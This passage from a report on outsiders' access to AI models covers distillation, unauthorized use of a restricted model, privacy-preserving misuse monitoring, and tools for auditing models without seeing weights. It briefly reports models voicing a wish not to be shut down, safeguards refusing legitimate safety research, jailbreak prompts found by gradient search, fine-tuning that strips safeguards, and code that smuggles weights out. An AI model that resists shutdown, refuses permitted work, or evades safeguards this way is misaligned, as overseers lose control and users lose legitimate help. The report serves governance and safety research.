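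American policy has moved towards punishing the copiers. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the White House memorandum, issued a day later, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised that the administration would help American companies identify copying campaigns, AP (2026) reported. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it, according to CNN.

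Governments would have less reason to threaten sanctions over distillation if hosts could prevent it themselves. For models on general sale, the expectation that users could not reproduce them has failed in the sense that mattered to Shevlane, because competitors can acquire a useful part of a model's capabilities, free of the host's rules, even if the weights stay on the server.

### Keeping unapproved people out

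Anthropic's regional ban had therefore already failed to keep out determined users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) likewise describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda even though the company does not allow access from there. Almost anyone outside the banned regions could sign up for these services, so a better test of a developer's control is a model it offers only to organisations it has picked.

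Claude Mythos Preview was such a model. Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. A small group of outsiders began using it on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They got in through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. They had used it continuously, however, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story later that month. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

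If those reports are accurate, intruders gained access to the model Anthropic guarded most closely, and the company either failed to notice them or failed to shut them out before journalists wrote about them. The weakness was an ordinary one, since a developer can vet its customers carefully and still be exposed through suppliers, former passwords or a partner's poor security. In one of the cases Anthropic described in September, criminals stole an AI access key from a company they had hacked and used it for about three weeks to attack others. To the host, their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

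Unapproved people gained access to Mythos Preview on the first day, so the restrictions did not limit it to approved users. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that restricting access can keep unauthorized use small and let the developer end it. The known breach involved one small group, while Anthropic's public models attracted thousands of fraudulent accounts. The reports also describe people using Mythos Preview without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could still lock them out.

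### What does monitoring cost the user?

All this detection depends on the host being able to read what people send, and Anthropic's September report gives an idea of how much a host can see. The company found that Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. From these requests, Anthropic learned that one user, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person, and that another had revealed working passwords belonging to several large Chinese companies. These users believed they were using a Chinese model and did not know that an American company could read their messages.

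Shevlane wrote in 2022 that monitoring could respect privacy, and pointed to techniques that Trask and colleagues had collected, but he listed this among the unsolved problems. The problem became pressing in 2026 because of zero data retention, an option under which a provider deletes a business customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need such terms. A provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot later connect requests that seem harmless one by one.

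OpenAI faced this conflict with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. It offered the model to vetted defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, but warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access to such models under zero data retention. It was especially concerned about customers who use the models through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about who is making requests and why.

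Anthropic went further and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it at once is not enough. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule difficult to accept. Some handle legal or medical material that only particular people may see.

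Both companies then proposed to monitor data without holding it in readable form. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that keeps records on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any problem it finds. Even when the software flags text, OpenAI's staff see it only if the customer chooses to share it. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. Anthropic announced its version in September. As The Stack pointed out, customers must still store data that Anthropic's software can examine. However, they can keep it in their own cloud accounts, and the warnings go to their own security staff.

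Neither announcement mentions Shevlane, although both systems attempt what he asked for. They should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, since the bank wants to know about the misuse, but they look weaker when the customer is doing the harm. Under OpenAI's design, the company can still act on a signal, but it has to judge the customer without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's design relies on the customer's staff to follow up a warning. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways researchers tied to hostile states have evaded its controls.

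Anthropic planned to introduce its system in stages from the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible organisations use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention. Anthropic says some security customers who already had those terms may keep them for Mythos 5.2. For these customers, it has temporarily given up the stored records that it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse.

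## What access do outside researchers need?

A developer that hosts its model also decides how much outsiders can learn about it. In 2022, Shevlane suggested ways to support remote research, based on his own ideas about what would help. The following year, two researchers in Oxford asked the people who would use such a service what access they needed.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) set out to find the minimum access outsiders need to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Shevlane's chapter plainly influenced their work. They present structured access as a possible way to provide what researchers need, quote his definition of the term, and thank him for guidance throughout the project.

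### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager divide access to a language model into five categories, according to what a researcher can do with the model or learn about it.

Sampling means sending the model prompts and collecting its replies, often thousands of them through an API. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues needed only this access to test GPT-3.5 on puzzles that tempt people into quick, wrong answers. Some services also show the probability the model gave to each possible next token, or let the researcher change how the software chooses among them. At a "temperature" of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings the replies vary more.

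Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the training rewards those that score well, for instance with human raters. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained on human ratings and found that this training made the models more likely to give answers expressing a desire not to be shut down. Researchers who can only send prompts to a model cannot run this kind of experiment.

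Inspecting means looking at a model's internals without changing them. A researcher might want to see the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input. Collin Burns and colleagues searched activations for signs of whether a model represents a statement as true, which may differ from its output.

With modifying access, a researcher can change those internals and see what happens. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 works out that Mary is the recipient when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gives something away. While the model processed one input, they replaced some of its activations with activations from another. If replacing one component's activations changes the answer, that component probably helps produce it.

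The last category, which Bucknall and Trager call "meta", is information about the model and related material. It includes the training data, the model's size and design, versions saved during training, and families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size. Catherine Olsson and colleagues used versions saved during training to study how models develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

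Bucknall and Trager drew up these categories before developers began selling models that write out long chains of reasoning and then answer. Researchers' access to that reasoning has since become a separate question. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of it.

### What researchers used, and what they gave up

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety to see which kinds of access researchers relied on. Of these, 19 were about alignment (making models behave as their users want), 15 about evaluation, 25 about interpretability, and 7 about robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs). The table shows how the researchers got access to the models they studied.

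| Authors' affiliation | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Academia | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Company researchers mostly studied models their employers had built, while academics mostly downloaded a model or used an API. Research that relied on an API alone was largely restricted to evaluations, which made up five of the six such papers. None of the six was about alignment or interpretability. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which the APIs of the time barely supported.

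The sample is small and favours companies' work. Over five days in April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 30 papers that five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) had published since 2020, and 36 papers that cited those. Because of this selection, the finding that about half the papers used internal models is weak evidence about safety research as a whole. The contrast between companies and universities is more informative, though it rests on only 18 academic papers.

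Published papers are also limited as evidence because they don't show which projects researchers dropped for lack of access. To learn about those projects, Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve researchers, eight of whom worked mainly at universities. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often determined whether they pursued a project at all. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but could not start without a practical way to fine-tune one. Another wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on OpenAI's models, but the API offered only supervised fine-tuning.

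Open models were often a poor substitute for closed ones in 2023 because they were much weaker. One interviewee studied how models keep track of statements such as "let X stand for sunflowers". GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, so they were of little use for finding the mechanism behind the ability. Seven of the twelve interviewees said that some abilities appeared only in the largest models, whose internals outsiders could not examine.

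Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they used. This can lead to mistaken explanations. For example, an essay by the pseudonymous writer "janus" explained the odd uniformity of one OpenAI model's answers by assuming that the model was trained on human ratings. After publication, several credible sources told janus that it was not. Another interviewee said that OpenAI sometimes swapped one model for another in the middle of a study without telling anyone.

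The interviews also gave evidence that outside researchers don't always need deeper access. Evaluators said they could do a lot of useful work with only prompts and replies, although collecting enough replies for a reliable result could be expensive. Interviewees broadly agreed that interpretability research needed the deepest access and was not yet mature enough to support confident claims about safety, though only two of them were interpretability researchers, too few to represent the field. In 2023, interpretability therefore had the least to offer evaluators in the short term.

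### The research API, three years on

Bucknall and Trager concluded that developers should build "research APIs", services that give approved researchers more than ordinary customers get. They recommended five additions to basic sampling:

- information about a model's size, training data and fine-tuning;
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods;
- stable versions that remain available after newer models come out;
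- supervised fine-tuning at least, with more flexible kinds for trusted researchers;
- families of related models.

The proposal left out access for inspecting and modifying model internals because such access was too sensitive and the methods that relied on it were too immature. This made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it offered little to interpretability researchers, who needed that access most. Whether a developer can grant it safely depends partly on the technical systems for remote inspection.

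The proposal also involves security risks. Someone who can see enough of a model's activations can approximate its weights, and even publishing a model's size might give competitors a target. Bucknall and Trager therefore suggest giving the most sensitive access only to the researchers a developer trusts most, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and giving no one more access than their project requires. A researcher who signs such an agreement may be unable to publish results that depend on what they have seen.

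Bucknall and Trager also catalogued what three leading developers offered through their APIs in August 2023:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | For the five likeliest tokens | No | No |
| Control over sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Only for basic GPT-3 models | Not as standard, but customers could ask | No |
| Families of models | Yes | Yes | No |
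| Details of design, size and training | No | No | No |

Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn or restricted several of these features. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for token probabilities from the GPT-5 series generally failed with an error that reasoning models do not support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. Anthropic has dropped the main sampling controls, including temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, these settings have had no effect on Claude since Opus 4.7.

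OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service to ordinary customers. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, turned away lapsed users in July, and will cut off active customers in January 2027. Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that will happen on 14 January, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. In an email to developers, quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI explained that newer models follow instructions better, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". That makes sense for a business that wants a model to follow its house style, but it doesn't help a researcher studying what fine-tuning does to a model.

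Stable versions are the only item on the list with clear progress. OpenAI now sells versions with dates in their names, so researchers can tell which one they are using. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster, but it may withdraw previews after about two weeks. Bucknall and Trager asked for lasting availability, which advance notice does not provide. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on it after that will have to ask the sales team whether they can pay for dedicated capacity.

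Access to families of models has been worse. Developers still sell models in several sizes, but comparing them is useful for research mainly if they were otherwise trained alike. Researchers also want base models, which were trained only to predict text, to see what later training changed. A user's list in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, the base models that replaced GPT-3.

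Ordinary customers get this access, and some outside groups have private agreements for more. But a university researcher without such an agreement has less control over these companies' newest models than over the models of 2023. The companies may see little demand for these controls. They also have a security reason to withhold token probabilities, which reveal more about a model than the single word it outputs and can help someone copy it.

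Meanwhile, researchers have gained better options outside these companies. They can download models far more capable than the ones Bucknall and Trager's interviewees struggled with, and they no longer need their own hardware to train them. The American company Thinking Machines offers Tinker, an API for fine-tuning and running open-weight models on its servers. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicts that Tinker will make reinforcement learning experiments substantially easier and lead to more safety papers that use large models. Much of the flexible fine-tuning that Bucknall and Trager wanted from the leading developers is therefore now available for open models instead. That is enough to study how language models behave in general, but not to find out what is wrong with a particular closed model that millions of people use.

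### Can auditors rely on prompts alone?

An auditor, unlike most researchers, has to study a particular model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors cannot do this well just by sending prompts and reading the replies. The paper, which Bucknall co-wrote, draws on his work with Trager and describes research APIs as a form of structured access.

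The paper borrows its vocabulary from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. The paper adds the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

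Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and failing to find a fault doesn't show that the model has none. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault. If a filter screens the model's answers, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model itself is safe or the filter is catching its bad answers.

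White-box access lets auditors search for faults more efficiently. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output, and follow them towards an input that makes the model misbehave. This is harder with text than with images, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers have found ways round this, and the resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

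Black-box auditors can get some of the benefits of white-box access by using open models. Casper and colleagues note that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find a prompt that worked on an open model, then trying it on the closed one. Prompts written by people were also among the most effective attacks on language models. White-box access helps auditors find more attacks, but they can still find effective ones without it.

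The case for letting researchers fine-tune models is stronger, because a little fine-tuning can undo the safeguards that developers add after the main training. An auditor who can only send prompts may get a refusal and learn little about what the model can do. Fine-tuning lets the auditor find out what the model would do for someone who stole the weights, or for a customer who is allowed to fine-tune it.

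The argument is weakest on interpretability. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. The auditor could train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence that the model does not pander than any number of sample conversations. But the activations of a capable model given the statement "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly contain some trace of it, whether or not the model panders, so the test would rarely provide this evidence. The classifier could also fail only because it was too crude. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect, which fits with what Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had said a few months earlier.

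Developers can provide outside-the-box access without any new scientific advances. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has run can concentrate on what the developer missed. Training data can also reveal problems directly, as when researchers found child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. Some of this information may be commercially sensitive, but a developer can share documents with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without giving anyone the model.

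*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. Black-box tests show how the system would really behave, and the same test works on any model however it is built. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient, and the paper also discusses when auditors need more. The two positions differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters in practice because a rule that sets a minimum may become the standard that companies work to.

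Neither paper reports an experiment in which several teams audit the same model with different levels of access and compare the faults they find, which would settle how much access matters. Casper and colleagues mostly cite studies of single techniques, which show that deeper access makes more tests possible but not how many more dangerous faults an audit would catch. They also make a more modest recommendation that doesn't depend on the answer, which is that every audit should state what access the auditors had. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether an audit found no faults because the model is safe or because the auditors had too little access to find them.

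As of January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, every known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. Regulators have since begun to set minimum levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that the minimum under the EU's code of practice is black-box access, and that this gives no more than basic assurance.

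### Which people, and which parts of the model?

Casper and colleagues focused on auditors, and Bucknall and Trager on researchers. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) try to cover everyone who might get access. They describe any access decision in terms of three things. The *model aspect* is what the developer shares, such as the weights, the training data or the outputs. The *access style* is what people may do with it, classified using Bucknall and Trager's categories. The *access group* is who gets it, whether company staff, governments, auditors, researchers or the public.

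A developer might let the public sample a model's outputs, let university researchers fine-tune it, and let a government institute inspect its activations. The same kind of access may be very useful to one group and useless to another. Kembery and colleagues object to the common practice of placing models on a single scale from less to more open, because it suggests that benefits and risks rise steadily as a developer shares more. The kinds of access also overlap, since researchers have recovered part of a commercial model's weights through its ordinary API.

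The paper calls for research more than it reports findings. It says experts lack the data to judge how much benefit or risk each kind of access adds. It asks testing organisations to measure how a model's dangerous abilities change with the access people have. It also asks companies to publish their criteria for widening, narrowing or refusing access, and gives them about a year to do so. At the end of 2024, according to the paper, no major law explicitly distinguished between styles of access. The EU's code has since begun to do so for outside evaluators.

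Kembery and colleagues, one of whom had helped to develop structured access, also describe it as a good example of an academic idea that "has shaped research directions and policy discourse". As evidence, they cite two papers from 2023, one on ways of releasing models and one on the risks of publishing powerful ones. These papers and Bucknall and Trager's study support the claim about research, but they don't show that the idea changed a decision by a government or company.

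### Insiders and outsiders

These papers mostly treat a model as something to study. By 2026, models had become good enough at research that outsiders also wanted to use them as tools. Nardo's *Third-party model access* (2026) defines the "model access gap" as the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outside safety researchers and auditors can use. "Model access parity" means that this gap is small.

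In a longer essay that July, *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo argued that achieving parity should be one of the main priorities of safety researchers outside the companies over the next six to twelve months. The essay mentions neither Shevlane nor Bucknall and Trager, and seems to have reached the subject independently. It lists five causes of the gap, starting with the one Nardo expected to matter most:

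1. The developer never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that block some legitimate work.
4. Outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily as insiders do, or the developer limits how much they can use it.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

The main argument is that a fixed delay in access puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up. Nardo illustrates this with a three-month delay and figures from a forecast. In the forecast, the best internal model of June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while the model from three months earlier makes it about twice as fast, so insiders have an advantage of 1.4 to 1. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, and the same delay gives insiders an advantage of more than nine to one.

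Those numbers are only as reliable as the forecast, and Nardo says they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders will often work on subjects where AI helps less than it does with software. The reasoning holds without the numbers, provided that progress keeps accelerating in this way. If progress slowed to a steady rate, a three-month delay would continue to set outsiders back by about the same amount.

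Nardo doubted that safeguards would be much of a problem, having seen no complaints from safety researchers. Several researchers replied that safeguards had been a problem for them. One said that safeguards against hacking had been "a huge issue" for their work on keeping AI systems under control. Another, who works on long-term strategy, found that Anthropic's Fable refused fairly often even when asked only to review documents. But another researcher had put about two million tokens of interpretability work through Fable without a problem. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, so they show that safeguards sometimes obstruct safety research but not how often.

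One reply distinguished using a model for research from studying the model itself. Someone who wants help with their research needs the best model with few restrictions. Someone who wants to study the model needs fine-tuning and access to its internals, much as Bucknall and Trager had found, and may also want to write the opening of the model's response and see how the model continues it. A developer could meet all of the first group's needs without meeting any of the second's.

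The same commenter was fairly hopeful about the second group, expecting that as models become more powerful, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees and so will need interfaces that are safe even if a user is hostile. Once companies have built these for their staff, letting in a few outsiders should take little extra effort. Redwood Research similarly thinks Tinker's design could let companies give fewer of their own researchers direct access to a model.

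Nardo lists many outsiders who might be given access, including auditors, grant-makers, academic laboratories and groups working on cyber defence, but acknowledges that a handful of them might provide most of the benefit. A short list would also be safer because each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model gives intruders another possible way in, as the Mythos Preview breach showed.

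The discussion under the essay also showed how hard it can be to find out what access outsiders have. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards so that it could test the model before release. A commenter said that Apollo Research, another testing group, did not have a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research. Asked about METR's access to Fable, a member of its staff said that always working under those safeguards would badly hamper METR's measurements, but that, as far as they knew, METR had not said publicly what access it had beyond the evaluations it had published. Some commenters thought this discretion was reasonable because special access attracts hackers and leads other groups to ask for the same. Others thought it was clearly wrong for evaluators to bar themselves from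 complaining in public about a model already on sale.

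## Can outsiders study a model's internals without receiving a copy?

In 2022, Shevlane left open the technical question of how much of a model's inner workings a developer can show outsiders before one of them could steal the model. Interpretability research in particular depends on the answer. He suggested leaving the model where it is and bringing the researcher's code to it. Several groups have since built systems that do this, and by 2026 these systems worked on very large models that anyone can download. Progress with closed models has been much slower.

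### Sending the code to the model

OpenMined, a non-profit that has developed privacy software since 2017, explained the method in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023). Its software, PySyft, takes the two sides through these steps:

1. The owner puts the private model or data on a server, along with a mock version that has the same format but invented contents.
2. The researcher downloads the mock version and uses it to write and test the analysis code.
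3. The researcher sends the code to the owner, with the question it is meant to answer.
4. The owner reads the code and approves or refuses it.
5. The server runs the approved code on the real model or data.
6. The researcher downloads the result and sees nothing else.

Government statisticians already use a similar arrangement. At the US federal research data centres, a researcher enters a secure building without electronic devices, writes an analysis and leaves. An employee then reviews the code, runs it and sends the researcher the results. With PySyft, researchers don't have to travel. They can also ask questions that the owner did not foresee, whereas an ordinary API only handles the kinds of request its designers built in.

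OpenMined calls this a customised version of structured access, but it did not get the idea from Shevlane. In 2022, he had pointed to OpenMined as a group already building what he had in mind. PySyft comes more directly from structured transparency, the subject of a 2020 paper whose lead author, Andrew Trask, works at OpenMined.

Shevlane was especially hopeful about OpenMined's new partnership with Twitter. Twitter had studied how its service amplified political content, but outsiders could not repeat the study because much of the data was private. According to Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* (2022), OpenMined would first let them repeat it on synthetic data, and Twitter hoped to offer the real data later. It is unclear how far the project got. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*,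 list Twitter among the three companies in OpenMined's pilots, but a case study on the UK government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, lists only the other two, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. According to CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, Elon Musk dismissed the teams responsible for transparency and closed the service's research API after he bought Twitter in October 2022.

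The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots ended in November 2023. They were part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies formed to combat extremist content online after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Four outside researchers queried logs of users' interactions with the two companies' recommendation algorithms. PySyft applied differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out what a particular person did, and the data owner limited how much the researchers could learn in total. Researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

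PySyft is free, and neither account includes the cost of staff time. The pilots showed that companies will let outsiders run code on private data if the companies can read the code first. But the researchers studied records of what the algorithms had done, which is very different from examining a language model's internals.

### How much data leaves the server?

Someone studying a language model's internals usually wants its activations, and there are a great many of them. GPT-3 makes a convenient example because OpenAI published its dimensions. Its 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 350 GB. It has 96 layers, and for every token each layer passes on a vector, or list, of 12,288 numbers. Saving one vector per layer therefore takes

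96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.4 MB per token,

and a text of 1,000 tokens (around 750 words) yields about 2.4 GB. Often the researcher only needs a summary of all this. Fifty averages for each layer would come to about 10 kB.

| What leaves the server | Size | Time to send at 60 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 350 GB | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One vector per layer for 1,000 tokens | 2.4 GB | About 40 seconds |
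| Fifty averages per layer | 10 kB | Less than a millisecond |

Hosts prefer to return summaries partly because they are much quicker to send. Summaries also give less information to anyone trying to steal the model. If a host returned every vector, then after about 150,000 tokens of text it would have sent as many bytes as the weights occupy.

Data volume is only a crude measure of what leaks, though. The vectors for those 150,000 tokens would not be a copy of the weights, but a full description of the model's design would fit easily into 10 kB, and competitors might value it highly. Even limited outputs can reveal details of a model's design. An attacker could also write code that hides pieces of the weights in what looks like a table of averages, then collect them over many requests. A host therefore has to check what the code computes as well as how much data it returns.

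### A shared laboratory for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers inspect large models remotely and free of charge. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million grant. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the service and NNsight, the programming library that researchers use with it. They cite Shevlane's chapter and set out to build the kind of structured access API that Bucknall and Trager had called for.

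A researcher writes a few lines of code specifying which activations to read or change. NNsight converts these into an "intervention graph", which describes each operation and where in the model it applies, and sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher has marked for saving. In one example, the researcher gives a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and uses three lines of code to raise three activations in one layer. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

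Working on the server also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over many volunteers' computers. With Petals, a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download it, alter it and send it back. The two systems ran a model normally at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much better models were available to download, but few university groups could run them. NDIF addresses this problem, and its pilot programme offered the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

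However, NDIF doesn't resolve Shevlane's question, because the models it hosts are already free to download and don't need protection from theft. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They think companies could adopt the design and still keep their weights secret, but they tested its speed and not its resistance to theft. A company would at least have to restrict what the intervention graph can save.

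By 2021, Anthropic had a tool called Garçon that let its own researchers examine and alter closed models running on a remote cluster. Giving this kind of access to people the company doesn't trust is harder.

### Can both sides keep their secrets?

PySyft's basic method protects the owner, but the researcher has to show the owner the code. An evaluator with secret test questions may not want the developer to see them, since the developer could then train its model on the answers, even by accident. A secure enclave, a sealed-off environment on a specially designed chip, can hide each side's material from the other.

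Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the company running the data centre can't read it. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. To show that the chip is genuine, it signs the fingerprint with a separate, permanent key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches that of the software they agreed on before the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it isn't colluding with the data centre.

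*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and names structured access as one of the ideas behind it. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions, so neither side risked anything confidential. The process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code. Approval would presumably take far longer with real secrets. The evaluator could also see the model's entire architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

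Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, without showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The industry group MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore. The paper reports that the method worked but gives neither the model's scores nor the cost of the tests. It cites the chipmaker NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from using an enclave. The paper builds on structured transparency and does not cite Shevlane.

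The evaluators saw only the model's replies, so this was still black-box access. Their prompts were also less secure than the design intends. In the full design, each side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Gemini's software contained proprietary components that did not meet this condition, and rewriting them would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with code it could not fully check. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services verified its fingerprint. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google not to access its prompts.

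The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, less than a quarter of what GPT-3's weights would need. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

Another 2026 project did look at a model's internals inside an enclave, but the model was open-weight. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read activations from GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote the account for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they have an interest in its success.

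Reading activations from GLM-5.1 took 33% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Most of the slowdown occurred because the inspection tool has to interrupt the model at every layer, so the computer's main processor sends instructions to the graphics chips one at a time. The enclave encrypts this traffic, which delays each instruction. Normally the software records the instructions for producing a token once and then replays them with a single command, so there is little traffic to encrypt.

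The percentage understates the total slowdown because it compares inspection inside an enclave with inspection outside one. In the most detailed timings, which seem to come from a different model, a run took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the inspection tool, and 2.17 seconds with the tool inside an enclave, nearly five times as long as the normal run. This delay would probably be acceptable to an auditor, since an audit needs far less computing than a service with millions of users.

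Enclaves can also fail. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known kinds of attack, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. Who bears the risk depends partly on where the enclave is. If the developer runs it in its own data centre, as Google did, an attack on the hardware mainly risks exposing the evaluator's questions, because the weights never leave the developer's premises.

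### Proving a claim without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and later prove that the model with that fingerprint achieved a certain score on a test. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

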